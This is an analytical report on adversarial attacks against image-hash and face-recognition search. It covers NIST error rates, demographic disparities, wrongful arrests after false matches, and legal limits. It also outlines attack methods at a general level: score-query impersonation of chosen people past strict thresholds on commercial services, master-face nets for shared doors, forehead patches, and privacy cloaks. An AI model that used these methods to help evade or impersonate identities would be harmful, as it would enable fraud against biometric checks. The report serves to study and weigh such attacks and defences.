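White-box success against the full defence averaged 11.8 per cent, but it rose with attack strength, from 0.09 per cent at the lowest to 4.6 per cent at the middle and 30.8 per cent at the highest. Against one hash, SimDINO, it reached 98.3 per cent at the highest strength, although the pictures were then badly degraded. Another hash, C-PDQ, matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, with or without the defence. Its perfect resistance to evasion is therefore meaningless, and excluding it raises the white-box average to 13.5 per cent.

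The white-box figures may also make the defence look stronger than it is. Sun and colleagues don't mention averaging over the defence's random noise in their attack, which an attacker who knows about the smoothing could do.

DualShield also gives a mathematical guarantee that no change to the upload below a certain size can turn a match into a miss, at a confidence level of 99.9 per cent for each pair. The size is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the limit is

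R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy comparisons that match, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and 5,000 comparisons that all match, p is 0.9986 and R is 0.2993. Seven of the eight hashes have exactly this average R, so it reflects the number of comparisons and is of little use for judging which hash is stronger. Ten times as many comparisons would raise R only to 0.36.

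The guarantee covers only very small changes. Changing every value in a 512-by-512 picture by one step out of 255 amounts to a change of 3.5, more than ten times the limit. Even the weakest attack in the tests could make changes of up to 40, so the defence's success at that level is an experimental result, which a better attack could overturn.

Hardening visibly alters pictures with some hashes. Hardened pictures scored 0.99 for structural similarity with C-PDQ but 0.70 with DINOHash, where the changes in texture were easy to see. Hardening also makes some hashes worse at recognising pictures after ordinary edits. With SSCD, a hash designed to detect copies, the system missed 79.3 per cent of pictures after the mildest crop in the tests, up from 2.0 per cent without hardening, so someone could evade it by cropping a picture, without calculating anything.

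Smoothing is slow because each pair of images takes 5,100 noisy comparisons. A service with a large gallery would have to use the plain hash first to pick a few likely matches, and an attacker who kept his picture off that shortlist would avoid the smoothing step.

Hardening also works only on pictures the defender can process before publication. That suits a photo agency, but for abuse images and anything else already in circulation, only smoothing is available. Sun and colleagues checked how often unrelated pictures match by chance, but they didn't test forced collisions. Their results therefore don't show whether DualShield would protect someone whose innocent picture an attacker had altered to match.

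## Face search and the cost of a wrong candidate

A false match between picture hashes could put an innocent person under investigation, and false matches between faces have already sent people to jail, even though no one attacked the system. Face search works much like a search for products or landmarks, but with an encoder trained on faces, such as FaceNet. Specialists call the query a probe and the embedding a template.

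### One claimed identity or a whole gallery

Verification checks a face against one claimed identity. A phone, for example, compares the face in front of it with its owner's stored embedding and unlocks if the similarity score reaches a threshold. Identification has no claimed identity, so the system compares the query face with every face in the gallery.

*Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide to tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two ways of returning the results. One is to return only the candidates whose scores reach a threshold, which may mean returning none. The other is to return a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight most similar faces, however low their scores are.

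NIST measures three kinds of error:

- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that reach the threshold.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return at least one candidate at or above the threshold.
- The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that fail to return them at or above the threshold.

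Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Without a threshold, a search for someone who isn't in the gallery still returns a full list, and every candidate on it is wrong, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100 per cent. According to NIST, police searches have traditionally worked this way and rely on investigators to rule out the wrong candidates.

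### How errors grow with the gallery

Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for its Face ID phone lock, as Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by a NIST scientist, points out. That is a small risk when a stranger picks up a phone. In a search, every person in the gallery is another chance for a false match. If the comparisons are independent, NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance of at least one false match among N people as

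FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With an FMR of one in a million and a gallery of a million people, the FPIR is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. The next table applies the formula to other galleries. The last column shows how low the FMR would have to be to keep the FPIR at 0.3 per cent, a limit NIST uses in its tests.

| People in the gallery | FPIR at an FMR of 1 in a million | FMR needed for an FPIR of 0.3% |
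|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 1 in 170,000 |
| 350,000 | 30% | 1 in 120 million |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 330 million |
| 12 million | over 99.99% | 1 in 4 billion |

Real comparisons aren't independent, because every comparison in a search uses the same query face, and faces vary widely in how many others they resemble. Suppose one person in ten matches strangers at a rate of ten in a million and the other nine never do. The average FMR is still one in a million, but in a gallery of a million only about 10 per cent of searches return a false match, and each of those returns ten on average. The formula would therefore overstate how many searches return a false match and understate how many innocent people each of those searches returns.

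Family resemblance can also cause false matches. Grother attributes the highest-scoring false matches in a gallery of 12 million partly to twins and siblings, and partly to people enrolled under two identities, whose matches are actually correct.

The make-up of the gallery can matter more than its size. In an example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Two different women falsely match at a rate of one in 100,000, two different men at one in ten million, and women never match men. A search for a woman who isn't in the gallery then has an 18 per cent chance of a false match, compared with 0.8 per cent for a man.

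Most search algorithms compare the query with each stored face and apply a fixed threshold, but a significant minority adjust the scores to the gallery, which can keep the FPIR roughly constant as the gallery grows. The formula and the 63 per cent figure don't apply to those algorithms, and only a test of the full search can show their error rate.

### Accuracy in NIST's tests

The best systems are very good at finding someone who is in the gallery. For his 2026 talk, Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself among photographs of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. Searches using photographs taken up to 17 years later, and one in full profile, returned the portrait in first place with a high score. A few harder pictures failed or gave only weak matches. The demonstration used only one man's face, but the larger tests also show low error rates.

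In a NIST test with 12 million people enrolled from police mugshots, the best algorithm missed 0.12 per cent of the people it should have found, at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.3 per cent. This figure comes from *FRVT 1:N Identification*, an undated page by Neurotechnology, which took part in the test. The figure is probably more than three years old, because it matches the 99.88 per cent success rate that Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported for the French company IDEMIA in February 2023.

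With a threshold, Neurotechnology's algorithm missed 0.65 per cent of the people who were in the gallery. When NIST dropped the threshold and counted only whether the right person came first, the algorithm missed 0.13 per cent. Police therefore have a reason to search without a threshold, since it finds more of the people in the gallery, but such a search also returns a list of wrong names for anyone who isn't there.

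The newest round with public results is from August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm ranked first in all the mugshot tests, including one with 12 million people. It also said that errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs had fallen by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry. Although the announcement is good evidence of continued progress, it gives rankings without error rates, so it is of little use for estimating how often a search fails.

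Poorer photographs raise the number of misses. The trade publication ID Tech reported that in an older round with 1.6 million people and an FPIR of 0.3 per cent, IDEMIA's algorithm missed 0.16 per cent with mugshots and 0.35 per cent with visa and border photographs. These are official pictures of people facing a camera, and surveillance footage can be much worse. Grother warns that very low resolution can also produce false positives. In his example, a face of 32 by 24 pixels received a high similarity score against a different person.

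Grother says that a face search will always succeed if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, the stored picture is not too old, and the image is of adequate quality and has not been manipulated. An investigator with footage of an unknown suspect can check the quality and the age of the software, but can't know whether the suspect is in the gallery.

### Who gets more false alarms

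For its demographic test, NIST searched a gallery of 349,746 adults photographed at border crossings, using better-quality pictures from visa-style applications. It grouped people by sex and by four regions of birth, which stood in for ethnicity. For each algorithm, NIST chose the threshold that gave an FPIR of 0.2 per cent for East European women and used it for everyone.

In one NIST example, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for East European women, with roughly 40 in 100 searches returning a wrong candidate. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high, or 4 in 100. In a third, the rate was no more than three times as high, so the disparity depends heavily on the algorithm.

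Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the gallery, which held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women. If nearly all false matches occur within a group, as NIST generally found, the remaining difference is about 60-fold per comparison. West African women made up a much smaller part of the gallery, so their 19-fold difference per search means about a 50-fold difference per comparison. If the gallery held more West African women, their false alarms would rise even with the same algorithm.

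Critics have objected that NIST's pictures are too clean to represent real use. NIST replies that false positives vary between groups even with high-quality photographs, because developers trained the algorithms on data that wasn't diverse enough and didn't train them to equalise these errors. Worse pictures may widen or narrow the gap, depending on the algorithm. The criticism is therefore a better reason to worry about missed matches in grainy footage than to dismiss the demographic results.

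An operator can set the threshold based on the group with the most false alarms, but this causes more misses for everyone. It doesn't help when police search without a threshold.

### Who searches for faces

British police searched recorded images on the Police National Database more than 25,000 times a month, according to Home Office figures in Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. Live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, helped London's Metropolitan Police locate people in cases associated with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025.

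Live systems can have a tiny error rate per scan and still get a noticeable share of their alerts wrong. In a 2026 trial, police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces and got 209 alerts, of which eight were wrong. Those eight errors were 0.0009 per cent of scans but 3.8 per cent of alerts, or about one in 26. The second figure matters more to someone the police stop because of an alert.

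The same arithmetic applies to shops and other businesses, since most of their visitors are not on any watchlist. In an example from NIST, a casino with a list of 500 known cheats, an FMR of one in a million and 10,000 visitors a day can expect five false alarms a day. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the face recognition system used in shops by the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid had generated thousands of false matches.

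Border agencies and airlines often have an easier task. US Customs and Border Protection, which worked with NIST on a 2021 report, runs a face-matching system called the Traveler Verification Service. At an aircraft gate, the gallery may hold only a few hundred passengers, and nearly everyone who walks up is in it. With 300 passengers and a false match rate of one in a million, someone outside the gallery would have a 0.03 per cent chance of matching a passenger in it.

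Private services search pictures collected from the web. Clearview AI sells its search mainly to police, while PimEyes lets the public upload a face and see where else it appears. NIST's results provide little evidence about the galleries of such services, where a picture may carry the wrong name.

### From a candidate to an arrest

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw large sums from a bank. A face search on surveillance video returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, the officer in charge compared the result with her social media accounts and driving-licence photo, and appears to have approved the arrest on that basis.

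These checks tested only whether Lipps looked like the woman in the video. The search had already selected her for that resemblance, so a second look at her face added little. Bank records cleared her by showing that she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud in Fargo.

Biometric Update has variously reported that she spent four, five and six months in jail. She lost her house, her car and her dog. According to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026), her lawsuit alleges that police used the match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without corroborating evidence. Fargo police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software.

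A man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a stolen car from someone he met in a car park in April 2025. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes how investigators ran surveillance footage through a face search, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. He spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

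NIST says that similarity scores can't be read as probabilities, and each developer uses its own scale. An 85 per cent match therefore doesn't mean there is an 85 per cent chance that the police have the right man. If the real seller wasn't in the gallery, the chance that the top candidate was the seller was zero, whatever his score.

Reason could identify only one other investigative step, a photo line-up shown to the buyer and his brother. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explains the problem with such line-ups in a lawsuit for another man, Robert Dillon, whom police arrested after a Jacksonville investigator ran a face search on grainy footage. The algorithm selects a false candidate because he resembles the culprit. Police then choose the other faces in the line-up because they resemble the candidate rather than the culprit. The candidate is therefore likely to look most like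 the person the witness remembers. The ACLU makes this argument on behalf of its client, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the facts of his case.

A larger gallery makes both problems worse. The closest stranger in a gallery of 12 million faces will usually look more like the culprit than the closest in a gallery of 10,000, so the mistake is harder for officers and witnesses to spot.

The sheriff's office says it is wrong to assume that face recognition decided Richardson's case. The sheriff had said the year before that he would reject a match offered as probable cause on its own. But in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) faults the police for treating candidates as probable cause instead of as leads for an independent investigation. The rule was evidently known in Jacksonville, but by McConvey's account the police did not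 follow it.

By June 2026, the ACLU had identified at least 15 people in the United States whom police had arrested since 2019 after false face matches. An error rate can't be calculated from that number because it covers only cases that became public, and there is no corresponding count of searches.

### What an altered list could do

The accounts of these cases give no sign that anyone tampered with a picture. But an attacker could cause a wrong name to reach an investigator, and these cases show what can happen next.

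When a culprit hides from a face search, an innocent person can move to the top of the results. Suppose the search always returns eight candidates, with the culprit first and an innocent lookalike second. If the culprit has altered a picture so that he drops out of the list, the lookalike moves up to first place and the person ranked ninth enters at the bottom. The investigator still sees eight candidates and has no sign that one is missing. If the search returned only matches above a high threshold, the same attack would more often produce an empty list, which is at least a clear failure. Zhou and colleagues found that lowering an item's rank while keeping the other results plausible was much easier than raising the rank of an arbitrary item.

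Someone who wanted to frame a particular person would also have to get past human review. A face that looked nothing like the one in the footage would probably fail even a quick comparison. The attacker would do better to target someone who already resembles the person in the footage and ranks, say, 400th. The attack would then only need to move the target into the top eight, and the officer's comparison and the line-up could both seem to confirm the false match.

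Attackers need access to the pictures, which limits these attacks. A suspect usually can't edit a shop's surveillance footage, and police take mugshots themselves. But web galleries contain pictures from anyone, and Grother notes that some countries accept passport photographs supplied by the applicant. An insider could also change the index directly.

The published error rates describe what *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik and Hwang, 2026) calls a zero-effort impostor, someone who makes no deliberate attempt to match another person. They don't measure the risk from deliberate manipulation. Impersonation attacks and master faces are designed to produce false matches at a higher rate, while cloaks are designed to prevent a correct match.

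### Legal limits

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest limits on live face recognition by police in public places. Police may use it only for narrow purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras, which is how Clearview AI built its gallery. It classes searches with recorded footage, the kind that led to the arrests of Lipps and Richardson, as high-risk but doesn't ban them.

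Britain had no law written specifically for police face recognition when the Home Office began consulting on one in late 2025. Police relied on their general powers, within limits set by data-protection, equality and human-rights law, which courts can enforce. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where.

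The United States has no general federal law on police face searches, and Biometric Update reports that North Dakota has no law on the use of AI in police investigations. Some limits have come from lawsuits. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police cannot seek an arrest warrant based on a face match without independent evidence.

A federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, had shown that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented a fraudulent cheque. The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from many lawsuits, so the case can continue. The ruling doesn't decide whether the detective is liable.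 Osorio's complaint says that the detective's own department already treated face matches only as leads.

Eurasia Review proposes testing such cases by setting aside the algorithm's suggestion and asking what reliable, independent evidence still connects the person to the crime. The published accounts of Lipps's case include no such evidence. Those of Richardson's include only the line-up, which was not independent because he was in it as a result of the search.

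The main US example in retail is the FTC's action against Rite Aid, which barred the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The ban binds only Rite Aid, but the agency may take similar action against other retailers.

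## Altered faces

Someone who alters a photograph of a face, or wears something on their face, may want to stay out of the results, pass as a particular person, or match as many enrolled people as possible. The threshold and the other people in the gallery affect the chance of success differently for each aim.

### What each aim requires

In the next table, s(x, g) is the similarity between the altered picture x and a stored picture g, and τ is the threshold.

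| Aim | Search with a threshold | Search that always returns k candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Not being found | s(x, g) < τ for every stored picture g of the person | At least k other people score higher |
| Being returned as a chosen person t | s(x, t) ≥ τ, and nobody scores higher if t has to come first | Fewer than k other people score higher than t |
| Matching many people at once | s(x, g) ≥ τ for as many people as possible | No gain, because every search returns k people anyway |

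Suppose the threshold τ is 0.50 and Anna alters her photograph to pass as Ben. The altered picture scores 0.42 against her own stored picture, 0.46 against Ben's, 0.48 against a stranger's, and lower against all others. A search that applies the threshold returns nobody, so Anna avoids being identified but does not pass as Ben. A search that returns the top three candidates lists the stranger, Ben and Anna, so an investigator still sees her name.

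Passing as someone in a one-to-one check is easier than making a search rank that person first, because only the similarity to that person counts in the check. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) tested patches computed to make one person match another. On the encoder FaceNet, they passed the paper's threshold in 27 per cent of trials. They raised the average similarity to the target from 18 to 48 per cent, but lowered the similarity to the real person only from 75 to 69 per cent. On those averages, a search of a gallery that held both people would still rank the real person first.

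### Impersonation at strict thresholds

A bank or an airport can raise its match threshold to keep impostors out, but it then turns away more genuine customers. This used to stop attackers who could submit only a few pictures. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) report the first attack that gets past such high thresholds in no more than 100 attempts.

The attacker has no picture of the target and knows nothing about the system's encoder, training data or threshold. He can submit any faces he chooses and see each one's similarity score against the target's stored picture. Good face encoders arrange people in much the same way, so he can also use the scores to estimate where a surrogate encoder would place the target. A second network then generates a face for that position.

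An earlier version of this attack could pass lenient thresholds but rarely strict ones, because three errors added up. The surrogate arranges faces somewhat differently from the target system. A hundred scores only partly determine the target face's position, since an embedding has several hundred dimensions. And the drawn face doesn't land exactly on the estimated position. Kim and colleagues measured how much these errors affected the earlier attack. With all three, the average cosine between the drawn face and the real one was 0.33. It was 0.46 when the attacker used the target's own encoder, and 0.53 when the drawing was also perfect. The open encoders in the study need a threshold between 0.52 and 0.55 to keep the false match rate (FMR) at one in a million, so only about 0.2 per cent of the drawn faces passed.

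Kim and colleagues reduced each error without using more scores. They tested the result on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service, and on three open encoders. Amazon sets the default threshold at a score of 80 out of 100 and recommends at least 99 for law enforcement.

| Attack on Amazon Rekognition, 100 scores per person | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack, as repeated by Kim and colleagues | 21.1% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
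| New attack | 99.9% | 99.8% | 92.8% |

These figures come from LFW, a standard collection of press photographs. On two other collections, the new attack passed the threshold of 99 for 95.2 and 96.9 per cent of people. On the open encoders, at an FMR of one in a million, it succeeded for between 33 and 89 per cent, with the lowest rate against the encoder that differed most from the surrogate in design and training. Success fell to 0.13 per cent against another encoder, which had been trained in a way that led it to arrange faces unusually. The attack therefore exploits the similarity between today's encoders more than any fault specific to Amazon's.

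This is strong evidence that a high threshold alone doesn't stop an attacker who can read the scores. It is weaker evidence about a phone or an airport gate, which shows only whether it accepted the face. Kim and colleagues sent picture files straight to the service, but a gate uses a camera and may check for a live person. The drawn faces also looked unlike their targets, so an officer comparing the two would probably object.

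The tests were one-to-one, but a search might well give the same result. At an FMR of one in a million, an ordinary picture matches on average one stranger in a gallery of a million people, so if a face passes the threshold for its target, few other people in the gallery could rank above the target. Nobody has checked whether that holds for drawn faces.

### Master faces

A master face is an image made to match many different people, so it is useful to an attacker who doesn't care whom they impersonate. It resembles a hub, except that the attacker submits it as the query instead of adding it to the gallery.

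If a match requires a cosine of at least τ, a single face can match at most 1/τ² people whose embeddings are at right angles to each other, because the squares of a unit vector's cosines with any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. With τ = 0.52, the limit is three people. To match more, a master face needs a part of the embedding space where many people's embeddings lie close together.

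Researchers found the first master faces by searching the output of image generators for a face with many matches. Follow-up studies found that these faces worked only on outdated encoders and did no better than photographs of random strangers against modern ones.

In *Casting the Net!*, Paik and colleagues begin with the embedding space instead. Any point in it matches every face within the threshold distance, and so covers a small region. They look for a set of points, which they call a net, whose regions together contain as many people as possible from a large public collection. Points that each cover many people may cover mostly the same ones. Suppose that point P covers people 1 to 4, Q covers 2 to 5, and R covers 6 to 8. P and R together cover seven people, while P and Q cover only five, even though Q covers more people than R. Finding the best set is impractical for a large collection,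 but repeatedly adding the candidate that covers the most new people is much quicker and guarantees at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage.

A net made for one encoder is of little use against another. The attacker described by Paik and colleagues gets round this by buying access to the commercial service on which the target system runs. He can use the service's scores for pairs of his own pictures to work out how it arranges faces, except for an unknown rotation of the whole space, which doesn't change which faces are close to each other. Access cost about $100 in the test on Amazon's service. The target system gives the attacker only a yes or a no for each of five to 30 attempts.

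The next table gives the chance of at least one match in five attempts on Amazon's service, with people from LFW pictures enrolled. Paik and colleagues measured the values for one enrolled person. The values for 500 people come from the formula NIST uses for false positives in a search, with the chance for one person in place of the FMR.

| False match rate | One person, strangers' photos | One person, master faces | 500 people, strangers' photos | 500 people, master faces |
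|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.493% | 1.365% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.049% | 0.143% | 22% | 51% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.007% | 0.046% | 3% | 21% |

The attack is still unlikely to succeed against a single account. But if an office door opens for any of 500 employees, even the strictest setting in the table would let the attacker in about one time in five. To keep that chance at 1 per cent, an operator could enrol only about 22 people, compared with 144 if impostors merely tried strangers' photographs.

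The formula's assumption of independence is more reasonable here than for ordinary searches, because the master faces stay the same and only the enrolled people vary. But the staff of one office are not a random sample. If many of them look alike, the master faces will tend to match several of them or none.

The largest gains also rest on very few matches. A second collection contained 10,572 people, and at the strictest setting master faces matched 0.014 per cent of them, or one or two people. That was 1.75 times the rate for strangers' photographs, compared with more than six times in the first collection. The two- to threefold gains at a false match rate of one in 10,000 are more reliable because they are based on more matches.

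An attacker can't choose whom a master face will match, so it can open a shared door but is a poor way into a particular person's bank account. The faces in the Amazon test looked like white men but also matched women and people who weren't white, so a guard who saw the name and photograph of the supposed match would often notice the mismatch.

### Patches and glasses in front of a camera

An object worn on the face has to work through a camera, at changing angles and in changing light, whereas a file sent to a service keeps every computed pixel. According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), research on such objects began with patterned spectacle frames and moved on to stickers on hats, printed masks and even medical bandages, which attract little suspicion. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that results vary with how the camera captures the face and that users have trouble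 making good enough copies.

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, tested a printed grey forehead patch meant to hide the wearer's identity, not to impersonate anyone. They computed the patch using only the similarity scores of one encoder, ArcFace. Ten people wore it while walking towards a camera for a minute, indoors and outdoors, and turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. The gallery contained ten reference pictures of each wearer among public photographs of other people. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63 to 72 per cent of video frames. FaceNet, which was not used to design the patch, did so in 92 to 99 per cent.

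Oddly, the patch worked better on FaceNet, the unfamiliar encoder, than on ArcFace. In a digital test, a plain grey rectangle hid 2 per cent of faces from ArcFace and 16 per cent from FaceNet. A piece of someone else's forehead hid 6 and 68 per cent respectively, and the computed patch hid 81 and 86 per cent. Covering the forehead is evidently an easy way to confuse FaceNet, so most of the apparent transfer may have little to do with the computed pattern. The video test includes no misidentification rate for the same people without a patch, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

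A per-frame error rate also overstates how well the disguise works. At 25 frames a second, a minute of video has 1,500 frames. If ArcFace gets 63 per cent of them wrong, it still identifies the wearer in about 550, and a system that combines frames or keeps the best match could find him. The patch is also plainly visible to anyone in the room.

### Fawkes, LowKey and the passage of time

A cloak is applied to photographs rather than to the person in front of the camera. The owner alters each picture slightly before posting it, much as PIRE does for pictures in general. If a search company copies the altered pictures into its gallery, their embeddings lie far from the embedding of the owner's real face. A later, unaltered photograph of the owner, taken by a stalker or a security camera, should then match someone else.

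Fawkes, an academic tool released in July 2020, made this idea popular and had 500,000 downloads by the following April. LowKey, a web tool, followed in January 2021. Both computed their changes on known encoders and relied on those changes transferring to whichever encoders the search companies used. The protection fails if the gallery has even one good unaltered picture of the user, such as a snapshot that a friend posted, because one close match is enough.

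Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) raised a deeper objection in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. Once a company has copied an altered photograph, the owner can't change the alteration, but the company can change its encoder at any time. The alteration therefore has to fool every future encoder for as long as the owner's face stays recognisable, and pictures of someone at 20 can still identify them at 30. Using a better alteration on new pictures doesn't help either, because the company can ignore those and search the old ones.

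They tested two ways for a company to win, with photographs of 530 celebrities, 20 of whom took turns as the user of the cloak:

- The company simply waits. Fawkes no longer worked against MagFace, an encoder published eight months after it. LowKey failed against a version of CLIP that the researchers had trained further on faces, although CLIP had appeared in the same month as LowKey.
- The company runs the public cloaking tool on faces it already has and trains its encoder to give the original and the altered picture similar embeddings. This encoder recognised the users with high accuracy. The company could also detect altered pictures almost perfectly.

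Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that a cloak can leave people worse off, because someone who trusts it may post photographs she would otherwise have kept offline.

One argument for cloaks is that even temporary protection has some value. For example, making a search fail this year may be what matters to someone who has just moved away from a violent partner. LowKey's quick defeat is also weaker evidence against cloaks than it looks, since Radiya-Dixit and colleagues knew of no actual face search that used CLIP. Fawkes also received a major update in April 2021, which could protect new pictures of people who had none online before.

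A cloak could also use secret random choices that differ for every user, so that a company couldn't train against it by running the public tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that this might work but call it an unsolved problem, and it wouldn't help against a company that waits. They also limit their argument to published photographs. With a patch or a disguise, the order is reversed, because the operator chooses the encoder first and the wearer can adapt to it.

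The objection is convincing against any promise of lasting protection, because the company only has to get one better encoder eventually. It is weaker against a claim of a few months' protection, since it shows only that the user can't know how long the cloak will work, or even whether it works today, because the company's encoder is normally hidden from her.

### Cloaks made with diffusion models

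Older cloaks add a faint pattern across the picture. Newer ones use a diffusion model to redraw the face, guiding it so that the picture still looks natural but its embedding changes. This can alter the shape and texture of facial features, which might make the changes harder to remove and more effective against encoders that were not used to make the cloak.

*Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffAIM, a cloak that steers the embedding towards a chosen other person. *Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloak that does this while making an edit the user asked for, such as adding lipstick or glasses. Both teams computed each altered face on three encoders and tested it on a fourth. DiffAIM's success rate in one-to-one checks averaged 86 per cent across two collections of portraits.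 Flux-Guard's was 87 per cent on one of those collections and 76 per cent on the other.

Those checks used thresholds that accept one stranger in 100. The strict settings in Kim and colleagues' study accept one in a million, so the results of those checks are poor evidence of how a bank's system would perform.

Both teams searched a gallery of 504 people that included another picture of the cloaked person. The next table shows how often the chosen other person ranked first or in the top five with the encoder left out of the calculation.

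| Encoder | DiffAIM, first | DiffAIM, top five | Flux-Guard, first | Flux-Guard, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 43.6% | 98.6% | 78.8% | 98.9% |
| IR152 | 24.6% | 74.6% | 46.6% | 82.2% |
| FaceNet | 49.8% | 81.8% | 26.3% | 67.8% |
| MobileFace | 21.8% | 82.0% | 82.4% | 95.4% |
| Average | 35.0% | 84.2% | 58.5% | 86.0% |

The two sets of results are only roughly comparable. An older cloak that both teams tested came first in 27.9 per cent of searches in the DiffAIM study but 33.0 per cent in the Flux-Guard study. Flux-Guard's lead is larger than that difference, but not on every encoder.

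These are good results for impersonation, but they don't measure how often the owner's own name still appears, which is what a person seeking privacy would want to know. The owner may be in the top five along with the other person. DiffAIM states that a search is deceived if the picture resembles the other person more than its owner, regardless of everyone else in the gallery. Flux-Guard requires the other person to outrank the whole gallery. Neither condition requires the owner to drop out of the list of candidates.

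The altered picture was also the query in these tests. In a gallery of pictures copied from the web, the altered picture would be stored, and the query would be a new, unaltered photograph of the owner. Protection would then depend on how dissimilar those two pictures are, which neither team reports.

The evidence for commercial systems is more limited. In tests with 100 pictures from each collection, DiffAIM's altered faces averaged about 72 out of 100 for similarity to the chosen person on Face++ and 55 on Aliyun. They scored higher than the rival cloaks, but without each service's threshold, the averages don't show how many faces would pass as that person. Wang and colleagues also report high average scores for Flux-Guard on both services.

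Flux-Guard kept the highest success rates among the cloaks compared after compression, blurring and an attempt to clean the picture with another diffusion model. This addresses one worry about earlier cloaks, since websites compress uploaded pictures. It doesn't address the objection from Radiya-Dixit and colleagues that an encoder can be trained to recognise faces despite the cloak, because neither the DiffAIM nor the Flux-Guard tests include an encoder trained on faces altered by the method being tested. At least one of the four test encoders, FaceNet, dates from 2015, so the results don't show how the cloaks would fare against newer designs.

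### Protection and fraud

A woman hiding from a stalker and a man hiding from the police both need a picture that scores below the threshold against their other pictures, and the calculation is the same for both. Privacy requires only that the picture stop matching its owner. Moving the embedding towards a particular other person mainly helps fraudsters. If that person is real, a search can also return their name, and wrongful arrests have shown the risks of such misidentification. A cloak that only moved the embedding away from the owner would be less useful to someone trying to get into another person's account.

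The fraudster has other advantages over someone who publishes a cloaked photograph of herself. He can choose a system, learn which service it runs on and try again after a failure, and he needs to succeed only once. She does not know who will search for her or with which encoder, and her protection has to work every time. The same improvement in transfer may therefore help the fraudster immediately, but its benefit to her is uncertain.

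A bank can keep out digitally altered photographs by insisting on taking a live picture itself. Fraudsters have their best chance with systems that accept a supplied file, including those of passport offices in countries where applicants send in their own photographs. People whose pictures a search company has copied from the web have no comparable defence, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues hope legislation will protect them.

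Altering a face can make its owner easier to recognise after de-identification. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that replaces real faces with synthetic ones so that others can use the pictures without identifying anyone. The tool uses a face encoder to determine whose identity to remove. When an attack misled that encoder, the tool left more of the real identity in place. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, other encoders recognised the original person in 0.2 per cent of cases without an attack and in 8.5 per cent with an attack computed on CosFace, an encoder trained similarly to the tool's own. An attack computed on FaceNet, which was trained differently, raised the share to only 1.7 per cent.

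Rosberg and colleagues used computed noise and artificial fog and snow, not privacy cloaks. But a cloak also changes a face's embedding, so someone who cloaks a photograph of themselves before giving it to a newspaper that anonymises pictures this way could become easier to identify.

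## Defences and what they cost

A search company can defeat a face cloak by training its encoder on cloaked pictures, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed. Operators can protect other kinds of image search in much the same way through adversarial training, in which a program attacks the encoder at every step and the encoder learns from the altered pictures. Operators can also process pictures before encoding them, compute a mathematical guarantee of robustness, or check the results against other evidence.

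A defence that stops one attack may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. The defence can also worsen the results of ordinary searches, which probably far outnumber attacks.

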